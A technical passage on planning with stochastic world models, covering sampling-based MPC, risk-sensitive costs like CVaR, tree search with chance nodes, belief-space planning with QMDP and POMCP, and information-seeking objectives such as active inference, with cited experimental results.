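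Huang extends the result to plans of several steps, on the condition that the actions do not affect the covariance at any step. The proof also assumes that feeding the mean back into the model gives the mean of the next state, which is not true in general, and the result can fail without this assumption. Suppose the first state is $N(0,1)$ whatever the agent does, and the second state is the square of the first plus the second action. Rolling the mean forward predicts that the second state will equal the second action, so a planner aiming for 0 chooses 0, and the expected squared distance from the target is 3. The true mean is 1 plus the action, so the best action is −1, which reduces the expected squared distance to 2. Linear dynamics with noise that the actions cannot change satisfy both conditions.

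### Planning by sampling

Outside those cases, the planner has to estimate the expected cost. The usual method is sampling-based model predictive control (MPC):

1. Encode the recent observations into the current latent state.
2. Draw $N$ candidate action sequences, each $H$ steps long.
3. Roll the model forward $S$ times for each sequence and average the total cost.
4. Shift the distribution that generates the sequences towards the cheap ones, and go back to step 2, for $I$ rounds in all.
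5. Carry out the first action or the first few, take a new observation, and start again.

The cross-entropy method is a common choice for the fourth step. It draws sequences from a Gaussian, keeps those with the lowest cost, fits a new Gaussian to them and repeats. V-JEPA 2-AC plans this way. According to *V-JEPA 2*, it starts with mean zero and variance one for each action coordinate, and the robot carries out only the first action before planning again. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) instead takes a weighted average of the sequences, with weights that grow exponentially as the cost falls.

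Each decision takes $N \times I \times H \times S$ model calls. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 sequences, 15 rounds and 5 prediction steps, which takes 22,500 calls with one predicted future per sequence and 180,000 with eight sampled futures. The paper's planner, CoLaP, also scores each sequence with a switch to an alternative after the first or second step, which brings the total to 432,000. A graphics processor runs the calls for all the sequences in a round together, so on small problems the delay grows more slowly than the number of calls. Even so, in the time CoLaP takes for one decision, a planner with one predicted future could search 20 to 22 times as many sequences.

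This computation matters more for large models. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning takes about 16 seconds per action with V-JEPA 2-AC, and about 4 minutes when done by generating video under comparable conditions. The largest predictor in *RoboJEPA*, another latent model that plans with the cross-entropy method, has 8 billion parameters.

Planning with a stochastic model takes the least compute when $S = 1$. The planning algorithm in Huang's VJEPA paper uses this setting, rolling each random action sequence forward once and picking the one with the lowest cost. The chosen sequence may only have been lucky. Suppose 300 sequences all cross thin ice and each has an even chance of falling through. About 150 of the rollouts will contain no fall, so the planner will choose a crossing that looks safe over a slightly longer detour. Averaging several rollouts per sequence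 reduces this effect. Chowdhury and colleagues also use the same random noise for every sequence in a round, so that differences in score come from the actions.

### One model, two planners

Huang's second experiment with MDN-VJEPA measures how much averaging over possible futures can harm planning. A point robot starts near height 0 and has to pass a disc of radius 0.18 centred halfway along its route. It chooses one number, a sideways push between −0.55 and 0.55, which shapes the whole 12-step path. At the midpoint, the path bends randomly up or down by a further 0.24. A larger upward push makes the downward bend somewhat more likely, and random errors with a standard deviation of 0.018 shift the robot's height at every step. The objective is to minimise the length of the path, plus a penalty of 8 for a collision.

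Huang trained the models on 8,000 trajectories and had each planner choose from 41 pushes. The sampling planners used 128 futures per push, except the CVaR planner, which used 512. The table gives averages over five seeds, measured in the simulator.

| What the planner uses | Collisions | Path length | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the mixture | 55.6% | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| Full mixture | 0.25% | 1.16 | 1.18 |
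| Full mixture, CVaR | 0.16% | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Full mixture, chance constraint | 0.95% | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| One Gaussian | 0.00% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Two branches without spread | 6.0% | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| Point predictor | 55.9% | 1.20 | 5.67 |
| The true simulator | 0.18% | 1.16 | 1.18 |

The first four rows use the same trained model, so the difference between 55.6 and 0.25 per cent comes from how the planner uses the prediction. According to the simulator's formulas, a robot that starts at height 0 does best with no push. The two possible paths then pass the disc's centre at heights of 0.24 and −0.24, clearing its edge by more than three standard deviations of the noise. Their average runs through the centre, so a planner that uses only the mean rejects this option. It picks the smallest push whose average path clears the disc, about 0.22 upwards. The possible paths then pass at 0.46 and −0.02,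 and the lower one, which the robot takes about 58 per cent of the time, passes almost through the disc's centre.

Huang varied the collision penalty from 2 to 16, and planning on the mean still led to collisions in about 56 per cent of runs. A stronger penalty does not help because the average path contains no collision to penalise.

The Gaussian planner fails in the opposite way, because its single wide Gaussian assigns high probability to the disc unless the push is very large. Its path length of 1.45 is about what the largest allowed push produces. The planner with two branches but no spread ignores the small random errors, so it accepts paths that almost touch the disc.

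This small synthetic task suits the mixture. The state has two dimensions, the true distribution has two parts like the model's, and the planner is given the shape of the disc. A single choice also determines the whole path, so the planner that uses the mean cannot correct its course after the path starts to bend.

### Rare and expensive outcomes

A planner that minimizes expected cost ranks two plans equally if their average costs are equal, however different their worst cases are. Suppose one plan always costs 1, and another costs nothing 95 per cent of the time and 15 the other 5 per cent. The second plan has an expected cost of 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, so the planner chooses it.

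Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. In the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes, half cost 15 and half cost 0, so its CVaR is 7.5. The safe plan's CVaR is 1, so a planner that minimizes CVaR chooses the safe plan. A smaller fraction makes the planner more cautious. It chooses the gamble only if the fraction exceeds three quarters, and at a fraction of 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost. Estimating CVaR takes more samples because only the worst ones enter the average. At a fraction of one tenth, about 51 of Huang's 512 samples do.

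A chance constraint instead limits the probability of failure, $\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \delta$, and the planner chooses the lowest-cost plan that satisfies it. The gamble passes with $\delta = 0.05$ and fails with $\delta = 0.01$. The size of the loss makes no difference, so the gamble would still pass at 0.05 if the loss were 1,500 instead of 15. The constraint also does not reward reducing the risk below the limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, Huang's chance-constrained planner collided nearly four times as often as the planner that minimized expected cost, and its paths were no shorter.

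Sampling error can also let through a plan that is too risky. If a plan's real chance of failure is 8 per cent, a set of 128 samples will contain six or fewer failures about 11 per cent of the time, which puts the estimated chance of failure below 5 per cent. A planner that checks hundreds of plans will find some that pass this way.

Another option is to keep expected cost as the objective and give failure a high enough cost. Chowdhury and colleagues define cost as the time needed to reach the goal, and they assign the length of the whole episode to an agent that can no longer reach it. In their example, the direct path takes 10 steps and crosses ice, a detour takes 20, and an episode lasts 50. If the agent falls through the ice half the time, the direct path has an expected cost of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, so the detour is better.

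They present this as a method without a separate risk parameter, but episode length acts as one. With 50 steps, the planner crosses the ice whenever the chance of falling is below 25 per cent. With 200 steps, it would cross only if the chance were below about 5 per cent. In their main comparison, CVaR gave no gain over the plain average. The two planners succeeded in 79.9 and 80.0 per cent of episodes over the four tasks used to study the design.

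### Plans that exploit the model's errors

Scoring futures correctly doesn't help if the predicted futures are wrong. Searching over plans makes this worse, because it favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will look about 2.5 better than it is. With 1,000 plans, the gap grows to about 3.2. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose latent state has lost track of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, so the planner selects it.

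Pessimism is one remedy. MOPO, a method from 2020 for learning a policy from a fixed set of recordings, subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error from an ensemble and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. If the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true error, a policy's return in the real environment is at least as high as its return in the penalized model. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 10 for a plan with an uncertainty of 3, and 8 for a plan with an uncertainty of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$ the scores are 7 and 7.5, so the planner chooses the less uncertain plan.

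Optimism adds the uncertainty instead, giving 13 and 8.5, so the agent tries the unfamiliar plan. If the model was wrong, the agent learns that and does not repeat the mistake. This works only for an agent that can collect new data and survive its mistakes. A robot that must rely on old recordings, or that might fall off a ledge, needs the pessimistic rule.

An agent that learns by interacting can seek out uncertain states while avoiding training on uncertain predictions. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, by Liu, Peng and colleagues, adds an ensemble to DreamerV3 and rewards the agent for reaching states where the ensemble disagrees. It also excludes imagined rollouts from policy training if too many of their steps have unusually high disagreement. Because disagreement tends to rise along any rollout, the method compares each step with the average at the same depth. In a driving simulator,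 after 100,000 training steps, the car covered 502 metres per episode, compared with 391 for plain DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 against 2,449, but about equal per metre driven.

Du, Song and colleagues, in *ELVIS*, use an optimistic score to decide how far ahead to trust a rollout. ELVIS plans with an RSSM and an ensemble of critics, networks that estimate the future reward from a state. The score of a state is the average of the critics' estimates, $\bar V$, plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The return of a plan is

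$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda_t)\,\bar V_{t+1} + \lambda_t\, G_{t+1}\big]$$

and the weight $\lambda_t$ falls as the score rises. At a promising or uncertain state, the planner therefore relies more on the critics and less on further imagined steps. The uncertainty adds nothing to the return directly, because the return contains only the critics' average. A state that the critics agree is valuable also shortens the trusted horizon, so the score mixes value with doubt.

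Both remedies need an uncertainty estimate that rises when the model is wrong, which ensemble disagreement does not always do in an RSSM.

### Chance and choice in a tree search

Some planners build a tree of possible futures instead of sampling whole action sequences. MuZero, which plays Go and chess, searches such a tree with a learned deterministic model, in which each action leads to one next state.

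In a random environment, one action can lead to several states. If a search treats each of these states as another branch to choose from, it assumes that the agent can pick the outcome. In the choice between the certain cost of 1 and the gamble that costs 0 or 15, such a search values the gamble at 0 and prefers it. It would do so even if the cost of 15 had a probability of 99 per cent, which would make the gamble's expected cost 14.85.

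The tree needs two kinds of node. At a decision node the search takes the best action, and at a chance node it takes an average weighted by probability:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_c p(c \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,c) + \gamma V(s'_{a,c})\,\big]$$

Stochastic MuZero (2022) learns a model that splits each step into the agent's action and a random outcome. The action first leads to an "afterstate", the situation after the agent's move but before any random event. In the puzzle game 2048, this is the board after the tiles slide and before a new tile appears at random. The model then gives probabilities for a set of discrete chance codes, which represent the random outcomes, and the search samples a code and continues from the state it leads to. The search has to sample because the full tree is too large. With 4 actions and 32 chance codes, a tree five moves deep has about 34 billion endpoints, compared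 with 1,024 without chance.

A planner that searches a tree with chance nodes can also choose a different next action after each outcome. Planners that sample action sequences apply each sequence unchanged across all sampled futures, so they can undervalue a plan that lets later actions depend on the outcome.

### Stochastic training with deterministic planning

An engineer choosing a world model needs to know whether a stochastic one leads to better control than a point predictor. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei et al., 2025) tests several versions of the same agent. The agent plans with MPPI, as TD-MPC2 does, but its latent state consists of discrete codes. Each code is a point on a small grid, so nearby codes represent similar values. The transition model outputs a probability for every possible next code.

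The stochastic version learned faster than deterministic versions with the same codes. One of these was also trained with cross-entropy, so the gain does not come from that loss alone. Scannell and colleagues attribute the gain to sampling the next code when the model trains on multi-step predictions. Using the same latent state in TD-MPC2 improved that agent too. But the benefit depends on the discrete codes. With a continuous latent state, predicting a Gaussian or a Gaussian mixture sometimes led to faster learning than a point prediction on simulated control tasks, but much worse learning on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks.

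At decision time the agent uses the probability-weighted average of the codes instead of sampling, because Scannell and colleagues found that sampling added unwanted randomness. Their results are therefore not evidence for planning with a distribution. They think averaging works because the codes are ordered, so an average of two codes lies sensibly between them. Averaging would fail for the robot and the obstacle, where the point between left and right is a collision. Their tasks contain little of this kind of randomness, and they describe the gain as a benefit of stochastic models in deterministic environments.

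Comparisons between complete agents are harder to interpret. TD-MPC2, which is deterministic, outperforms the stochastic DreamerV3 on continuous control, but Scannell and colleagues trace DreamerV3's weakness to its reconstruction of observations. *LaLa-World* (2026) compares a latent predictor with a generative world model, using the same vision encoder and training data. The latent predictor planned better and took less computation to train and use. The models' training objectives also differ, so the result is evidence about predicting latents versus generating images, not about whether a model should be stochastic.

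ELVIS beat both TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 on average over 14 simulated tasks with camera images, and ranked first or second on each. Its world model is stochastic, but Du and colleagues' ablations test other parts of the method. Planning 15 steps ahead did much better than planning 5, and replacing the optimistic score with a fixed horizon weight caused a large drop in performance.

Replacing the Gaussian mixture in the planner with one Gaussian also lowered the scores. This mixture covers action sequences, not futures. If steering left and steering right both score well, a single Gaussian fitted to both has its mean at driving straight ahead, which scores badly. ELVIS keeps several Gaussians, updates each separately and carries out the first action of the best one. Planning with a mixture would also help a deterministic model.

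Du and colleagues also trained the three agents in simulation to spray sand evenly on a surface, then ran each five times on a real robot, where dust hid parts of the height map. ELVIS left the sand with a roughness of 2.2 millimetres, compared with 9.3 for DreamerV3 and 16.3 for TD-MPC2. In simulation, TD-MPC2 had done much better than DreamerV3. Du and colleagues attribute the reversal to memory, since TD-MPC2 sees only a short stack of recent frames while the other two have a recurrent state. The experiment supports keeping a summary of the past when the view is blocked, but we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from memory and how much from predicting a distribution.

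### Irreversible outcomes and frequent replanning

Chowdhury and colleagues tested sampling more cleanly by keeping a trained LeWorldModel fixed and adding a small network that turns its point prediction into random samples. They trained this network with the energy score on 5,000 new episodes, because LeWorldModel's errors are smaller on its own training data and would have made the spread of the samples too small. In most of their tasks, the agent can fail in a way that puts the goal out of reach, such as by falling through ice, breaking its arm or losing the object it is pushing.

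They also replaced the planner's usual objective, the squared distance in latent space between the predicted end point and the goal, with a learned estimate of the time to the goal. The squared distance is small for an agent that has fallen near the goal, even though it will never arrive. The learned estimate can differ between a trip and its return. Stepping onto the ice and falling takes one step, and no recorded episode leads back. A symmetric estimate would make the way out as short as the way in, so a fall would add at most one step to the estimated time to the goal.

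The table gives average success rates on four tasks, with no alternative sequences.

| Cost of a plan | One predicted future | Eight sampled futures |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Learned time to the goal | 67.9% | 88.9% |

Sampling helps much more with the better cost. Huang's formula suggests that this is because, under a squared distance, averaging over samples mostly adds the variance to the cost of the mean, and this variance is a small penalty for a fall that ends near the goal. A symmetric version of the time estimate scored only 61.1 per cent with eight samples.

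The gain from sampling is less certain than the table suggests. Chowdhury and colleagues' main comparison includes what they describe as the same planner, with eight futures and a single action sequence, but there it averages 80.0 per cent on these four tasks instead of 88.9. The gain over one predicted future is therefore 12 or 21 points, depending on which average is used. Extra searching does not explain this gain, because giving the planner with one predicted future 20 to 22 times as many action sequences improved it by 10 points on one task and hardly at all on the other three. Their training used information that a real robot would lack, since they used the simulator's record of positions to find and oversample the moments just before a possible accident.

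Chowdhury and colleagues' control task supports the argument that frequent replanning makes up for a point predictor's poor forecasts. In the task, random pushes move the agent around two rooms but do no lasting harm. The planner with one predicted future and the sampling planner both reached the goal in every episode. The single-future planner replanned after every ten actions, often enough to undo the pushes. Chua and colleagues' earlier result also fits the argument, since how uncertainty was propagated made little difference to an agent that replanned after every action.

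Replanning was not enough when the floor could give way. Both planners replanned every ten actions, but the one that predicted a single future succeeded in only 57.5 per cent of episodes, against 76.0 per cent for the sampling planner. The agent sees no warning before a fall, so planning more often would only repeat the same averaged forecast. If each of three steps across the ice has a 20 per cent chance of a fall, an agent that replans before every step still falls 49 per cent of the time.

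Sampling did not help when plans failed for other reasons. In a task that required moving a cube past a hole, LeWorldModel's latent state barely changed when the cube moved, and no planner succeeded in more than 1.5 per cent of episodes. In another task, pushing a block safely around a pit took more than the five steps the planner looked ahead. CoLaP succeeded in 13.5 per cent of those episodes, while LeWorldModel's original planner, which pushed the block straight across the pit, succeeded in 37.5 per cent.

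A planner that samples few futures can also miss rare dangers. Chowdhury and colleagues found no improvement beyond eight futures, but a typical crossing in their tasks failed half the time, so eight samples almost always included a failure. If the chance of a fall were 2 per cent, none of the eight futures would include one in 85 per cent of cases, and the planner would treat the ice as safe.

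## Choosing actions that reduce uncertainty

A planner that averages over sampled futures can avoid thin ice, but it assigns no value to testing the ice first. Most of the planners described so far score fixed action sequences, which cannot adapt to what the agent observes along the way. An agent that must gather information before it can act well needs a planner that values that information.

We can measure the difference in the tiger problem. In this version, the agent plays a single game that ends when it opens a door, and rewards are not discounted. As before, the reward is +10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which locates the tiger correctly 85 per cent of the time. The agent can also wait for a reward of 0, but this gives it no information.

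### What a fixed plan leaves out

An agent that starts with a belief of 0.50 and opens a door chosen in advance earns −45 on average. Listening first does not improve this, because in an open-loop plan the agent chooses the door before it hears anything, and each listen reduces the return by 1. The best open-loop plan is to wait, which earns 0. Replanning after every step doesn't help, because waiting leaves the agent's belief unchanged and it chooses to wait again.

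A closed-loop plan can do better. Suppose the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the other door. Two sounds agree with probability 0.745, so this takes 2/0.745, or about 2.7, sounds on average. The agent's belief that the tiger is on the side it heard more often is then 0.97. Opening the other door is worth +6.7, so the plan is worth about +4.0 after subtracting the cost of listening. Waiting for a lead of three takes 4.2 sounds on average and is worth +5.2, the best available. A lead of two was best in Kaelbling and colleagues' version, where waiting loses more reward because the game restarts after each door and later rewards are discounted.

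The Bellman equation over beliefs accounts for this. Written for the value of an action, it is

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o p(o \mid b,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(\tau(b,a,o),\, a')$$

where $\tau(b,a,o)$ is again the output of the Bayes filter. The maximum is inside the sum over observations, so the agent picks its next action after it has seen $o$. An open-loop plan moves the maximum outside the sum, which makes one next action serve every possible observation and can only lower the value.

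The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it. It is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it observes, but it can be zero. One sound moves the belief from 0.50 to 0.85, where opening a door still loses 6.5 on average. The agent would wait whatever it heard, so one sound alone has no value. Two sounds together raise the expected reward by 0.745 × 6.7, or about 5.0, before subtracting 2 for listening twice. A planner that looked only one observation ahead would never start listening.

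### QMDP, which expects to know everything next

Exact solutions of this equation are feasible only for small problems, and QMDP is a popular shortcut. It first computes $Q^\star(s,a)$, the value of each action for an agent that can see the state, and then averages over the belief:

$$Q_{\text{MDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q^\star(s,a)$$

The average accounts for the agent's present uncertainty, but $Q^\star$ assumes that the agent sees the state from the next step on.

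An agent that could see the tiger would earn 10. QMDP therefore scores waiting at 10, listening at 9, and opening the right-hand door at $110p - 100$, which is below 10 unless the agent is certain, so the agent waits. Waiting doesn't change its belief, so it keeps waiting forever and earns 0, although its estimated return is 10. The open-loop planner also waits forever, but it does so because it assumes it will learn nothing.

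If we remove the waiting action, QMDP listens because listening is the only harmless action left. It opens a door once $110p - 100$ exceeds 9, which happens at a lead of three. This policy is optimal, but QMDP finds it without valuing the information that listening provides. When the harmless actions in a benchmark are also the informative ones, a high score for QMDP is therefore weak evidence that it can choose actions to reduce uncertainty. Tan and Xu tested QMDP on a modified tiger problem in which every action returns a reading, and it achieved the optimal return.

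QMDP is also optimal, as Tan and Xu show, in the linear systems where certainty equivalence holds, because they offer no information to seek.

### Searching a tree of beliefs

A planner can approximately solve the Bellman equation by building a tree from the current belief. Action branches alternate with observation branches, as decision nodes alternate with chance nodes in Stochastic MuZero's search. Each node represents the belief that follows from one history of actions and observations. This tree also quickly becomes too large to build in full.

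In 2010 Silver and Veness introduced POMCP, which samples this tree instead of building all of it. Each simulation draws one particle from the current belief, treats it as the true state and runs a simulator forward from it. The simulated observations determine which branch the simulation follows, so the particles that pass through a node form a sample of the belief there. The planner can learn to open the left door on one branch and the right door on another, which makes listening useful. POMCP needs a simulator, though, and Silver and Veness assumed they had a correct one.

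Tan and Xu's method, PF-MCTQ, also learns the model. It tracks the current belief with particles, searches the belief tree for $d$ steps, and scores each end point with QMDP. At $d = 0$ it is plain QMDP, and as $d$ grows it approaches the exact solution. They bound the gap between its reward and that of the best policy for the true environment by a sum of four terms. They also measured each source of error separately on a small tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.8.

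| Source of loss | What reduces it | Rate in the bound | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect model, including the cost of exploring | Steps of experience $T$ | Total loss grows as $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{0.57}$ |
| Particle belief | Particles $J$ | $J^{-1/(2\kappa)}$, with $\kappa \geq 1$ | $J^{-0.59}$ |
| Sampled tree | Simulations $N$ | $N^{-1/2}$ | $N^{-0.50}$ |
| QMDP at the end points | Search depth $d$ | $\gamma^{d+1}$ | Factor of 0.80 per level |

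The last term is proportional to a quantity $\Xi$, the most an agent can lose, under any belief, by having to choose one action for all possible states instead of the best action for each. In the tiger problem with waiting and a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that sees the tiger earns 10 and QMDP's best single action scores 9.5, so $\Xi$ is 0.5. The bound multiplies this by $\gamma^{d+1}/(1-\gamma)$, which gives 9.5 at depth 0. This large bound reflects a real failure. By my arithmetic, even an exact search with QMDP at its end points prefers waiting at every depth up to 17, because QMDP's values still assume that the agent will see the tiger without having to listen for it.

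Searching deeper spreads the simulations over more branches, so the sampling error grows by a factor of roughly $\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|M}$ per level for $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $M$ observations. With three actions, two observations and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.8, each extra level multiplies the sampling error by about 2 but reduces the QMDP error by only 20 per cent. For a fixed number of simulations, the error bound therefore falls with depth at first and then rises.

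Tan and Xu's active-sensing problem shows the same pattern in practice. One of two hidden contexts applies and rarely changes. Two actions each give a reward of 1 if they match the context, but they reveal nothing about it. A third action gives no reward but provides a noisy reading of the context. The optimal return is 7.45.

| Search depth | Simulator calls per decision | Return |
|---|---|---|
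| 0 (QMDP) | 0 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 768 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 6.37 |
| 3 | 2,304 | 5.69 |
| 2 | 6,144 | 7.30 |

Among the first four rows, which use the same number of simulations per action, depth 2 does best. The last row uses four times as many simulations and nearly reaches the optimum. POMCP scored 5.47 with 768 calls and 5.52 with 3,072. A search with exact arithmetic never senses at depths 0 and 1, however accurate the reading is. If the reading is right only 65 per cent of the time, the search does not sense at depth 3 either, although sensing would be worthwhile.

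The guarantee requires strong assumptions. Whatever the state and action, the next state must have some minimum chance of coming from one common distribution, so that the environment keeps mixing. Every observation must have a positive probability in every state, there must be finitely many actions, and rewards must be bounded. The mixing condition fails if the tiger stays put while the agent listens, so Tan and Xu's version gives it a 5 per cent chance of a random move. The condition on observations fails if a sensor is precise. If an item is in one of 32 boxes and the agent then sees exactly which one, a filter with 32 particles has none in the right box 36 per cent of the time. The effective sample size can be high despite this failure. When Tan and Xu gave wrong boxes a tiny positive probability, a filter with no particles in the right box had equal weights and therefore a perfect effective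 sample size.

Tan and Xu's larger experiments use a planning depth of $d = 0$, because searching a tree over continuous actions and observations takes too much computation. PF-MCTQ did well at controlling simulated robots with part of the state hidden. On a four-legged ant with its position hidden, it averaged 893 late in training, against 599 for the better of two recurrent agents. This was after Tan and Xu had reduced the frequency of policy updates to stop a collapse. These results support filtering with particles, but they aren't evidence about seeking information, because the planner assigns no value to it at depth 0.

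### Belief search with learned diffusion models

Tree search with a neural world model takes very many model calls, and diffusion models are slow. In *VOiLA*, Hoerger, Joshi and colleagues (2026) therefore train diffusion models of the transitions and observations, then train small networks to reproduce their samples in a single pass. In their navigation task, the small networks were up to 105 times faster. A third network learns to score real pairs of state and observation above mismatched ones, and its scores are used as particle weights. The planner runs tens of thousands of simulations in parallel on a GPU.

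Simulated camera images never repeat exactly, so a naive search tree would start a new branch with every simulation and never revisit any belief. VOiLA adds observation branches slowly as visits accumulate and sends the other simulations down existing branches, where the planner reweights their states to fit the stored observation.

The main test put a simulated four-legged robot in a room with two internal walls, arranged in one of five layouts. The robot was not given the layout or its own exact position, and it received only small colour images. VOiLA learned from 50,000 random transitions in two of the layouts, and DreamerV3 learned from 600,000 in the same two, a number chosen to match VOiLA's total training time. Both succeeded in at least 86 per cent of episodes in those layouts. In the three new layouts, VOiLA succeeded in 98, 84 and 88 per cent of episodes, and DreamerV3 in 0, 46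 and 40 per cent. The layout where DreamerV3 never succeeded required a route to the south, whereas both training layouts required one to the north. Training DreamerV3 on more than four times as much data did not improve its result in that layout.

Planning online explains much of this, because a planner can work out a new route from the same dynamics, while a trained policy repeats its old one. Unlike DreamerV3, VOiLA also had the true states in its training data and a state variable for the layout with all five values, so its belief could include layouts missing from the data. VOiLA takes a second of computation per decision, while the policies take a hundredth of a second.

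A real robot running VOiLA, with models trained only in simulation, found a jerry can behind one of two boxes in all 10 runs. In one run the robot first settled on the wrong place, then explored and found the can. Hoerger and colleagues did not test the same learned models with a planner that ignores future observations, so it is unknown how much the tree contributes.

### Rewarding information directly

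A planner can avoid searching the tree by adding a reward for information. Suppose the tiger agent looks only one step ahead and receives a bonus of $w$ per nat of expected reduction in the entropy of its belief. The first sound is expected to reduce the entropy by 0.270 nats, so the agent listens if $w$ is above 3.7. At a belief of 0.85, the expected reduction from the next sound is only 0.145 nats, so the agent listens again only if $w$ is above 6.9. At 0.97, it opens the door unless $w$ is above 219. Any weight between 6.9 and 219 therefore produces the plan worth +4.0. With a weight of 5, the agent would listen once and then wait forever.

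The bonus does not depend on whether the information is useful. If the sounds revealed the tiger's colour instead of its position, the bonus would be the same, although the sounds' value of information would be zero.

Active inference, which began as a theory of how brains perceive and act, puts both parts into one quantity, the expected free energy of a plan. A preference distribution over observations takes the place of the reward, and the agent prefers plans that lead to preferred observations and teach it about its model. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, apply this to a neural world model that starts from nothing. Up to constants, the cost of step $t$ is

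$$\ell_t = -\log \hat p(y_t) \;-\; I(x_t;\theta \mid x_{t-1},u_t) \;-\; I(y_t;\theta \mid x_t)$$

where $\hat p$ is the preference, proportional to the exponential of the reward, $x$ is the latent state, $u$ the action and $y$ the observation. Each $I$ is the expected information about $\theta$, the weights in the last layers of the transition and observation networks.

Only those last-layer weights are uncertain, so the information terms have closed forms. For a latent state with $n$ dimensions, the transition term is $\tfrac{n}{2}\log(1 + \phi^\top S \phi)$, where $\phi$ is the network's feature vector for the state and action, and $S$ is a matrix that shrinks in directions the data cover. With three dimensions, $\phi^\top S\phi = 0.01$ gives 0.015 nats and $\phi^\top S\phi = 1$ gives 1.04, so the agent gains the most information from transitions unlike those it has seen. It improves its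 plan by gradient descent through the model and replans at every step.

The tests were four classic control problems that gave a reward only near the goal. The table shows the share of time the agent spent in the goal region during the tenth episode, averaged over ten seeds.

| Problem | Full agent | Without information terms | PETS with a tuned exploration bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
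| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

Without the information terms, the agent does worse than random on three of the four tasks. When the goal lies beyond its planning horizon, every plan has the same predicted reward and the agent stays near its start. Exploration adds nothing on the cart-pole, because random actions often swing the light pole through the goal. The mountain car is a weak test of any method, because the car can come to rest inside the goal region by chance.

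Nuijten and de Vries still choose the weight $w$ when they set the scale of the preference, because that scale determines how many nats a unit of reward is worth. One scale worked for all four problems, whereas the best weight for PETS ranged from 0 to 10. They expect the right scale to change for larger latent states, because the information terms grow with the number of dimensions and the preference does not. The cost function also counts the information in an unfamiliar region once for every step spent there, although the model learns much less from a second visit than from the first.

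### Noisy readings and unknown layouts

These agents learn about a model. In other problems the model is known except for some fixed fact, such as which rocks are valuable. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, treat this case as inference on a graph. Their starting point is a known trick for turning planning into inference. Give preferred outcomes a high probability, then compute which actions are probable. Used naively, the trick yields plans that count on luck, since the inference may explain a good outcome by a fortunate transition as easily as by a good action. The corrected objective is

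$$F + \sum_t H(u_t \mid x_{t-1}) + \sum_t \big[\,2H(y_t \mid x_t,\theta) - H(x_t \mid x_{t-1},u_t) - H(y_t \mid x_t)\big]$$

where $F$ is the free energy that ordinary inference minimizes, $H$ is conditional entropy, and $\theta$ is the unknown fact.

The sum over action entropies stops the planner from relying on lucky outcomes. In the bracket, one copy of $H(y_t \mid x_t,\theta)$ penalizes ambiguity, meaning places where readings are noisy. The remaining observation terms, $H(y_t \mid x_t) - H(y_t \mid x_t,\theta)$, reward novelty, which is the information a reading is expected to give about $\theta$. Belief propagation minimizes the objective, using modified probability tables that it recomputes on every sweep. The corrections act in opposite directions, so the usual convergence guarantees do not apply and Nuijten and colleagues have to damp the updates.

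They compared versions of the algorithm over 1,000 episodes in three grid worlds.

| Version | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary belief propagation | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With the correction for luck | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Also with the transition term | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method, ambiguity but no novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
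| Full objective | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, a scan makes all later readings sharp, so avoiding ambiguity is enough to make the agent scan. In RockSample, checking a rock gives a single noisy reading and changes nothing else. The agent checks rocks only under the full objective, and it then collects 98.7 per cent of the good ones. Under the other versions, it walks straight to the exit for a reward of 1.

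None of the five versions searches over beliefs. A tree search deep enough to reach the rock after a check would value the check from the reward alone, as it does with listening. The experiment therefore shows that the novelty term can replace such a search on small discrete problems with known rules, but it does not show which is better.

### Spread that no observation removes

EpicWorldModel uses a simpler method that rewards the spread of the model's own predictions. Feng and colleagues sample ten futures for each candidate plan with their flow-matching model, average the variance across them over the latent dimensions to get $U$, and minimize the squared distance to the goal minus $\beta U$. If a robot can't see the fridge, the sampled futures will contain different kitchens, and the bonus should draw the robot towards the unseen part of the room.

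In a large maze with a limited field of view, the two versions of EpicWorldModel reached the goal in 84 and 86 per cent of episodes, compared with 64.5 per cent for LeWorldModel. Giving LeWorldModel 20 times as many candidate plans raised its success rate only to 74.0 per cent. The maze results combine the effect of the bonus with the benefit of predicting several futures, but a simulated kitchen task separates the two.

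| How much of the goal is visible at the start | LeWorldModel | EpicWorldModel, no bonus | EpicWorldModel, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
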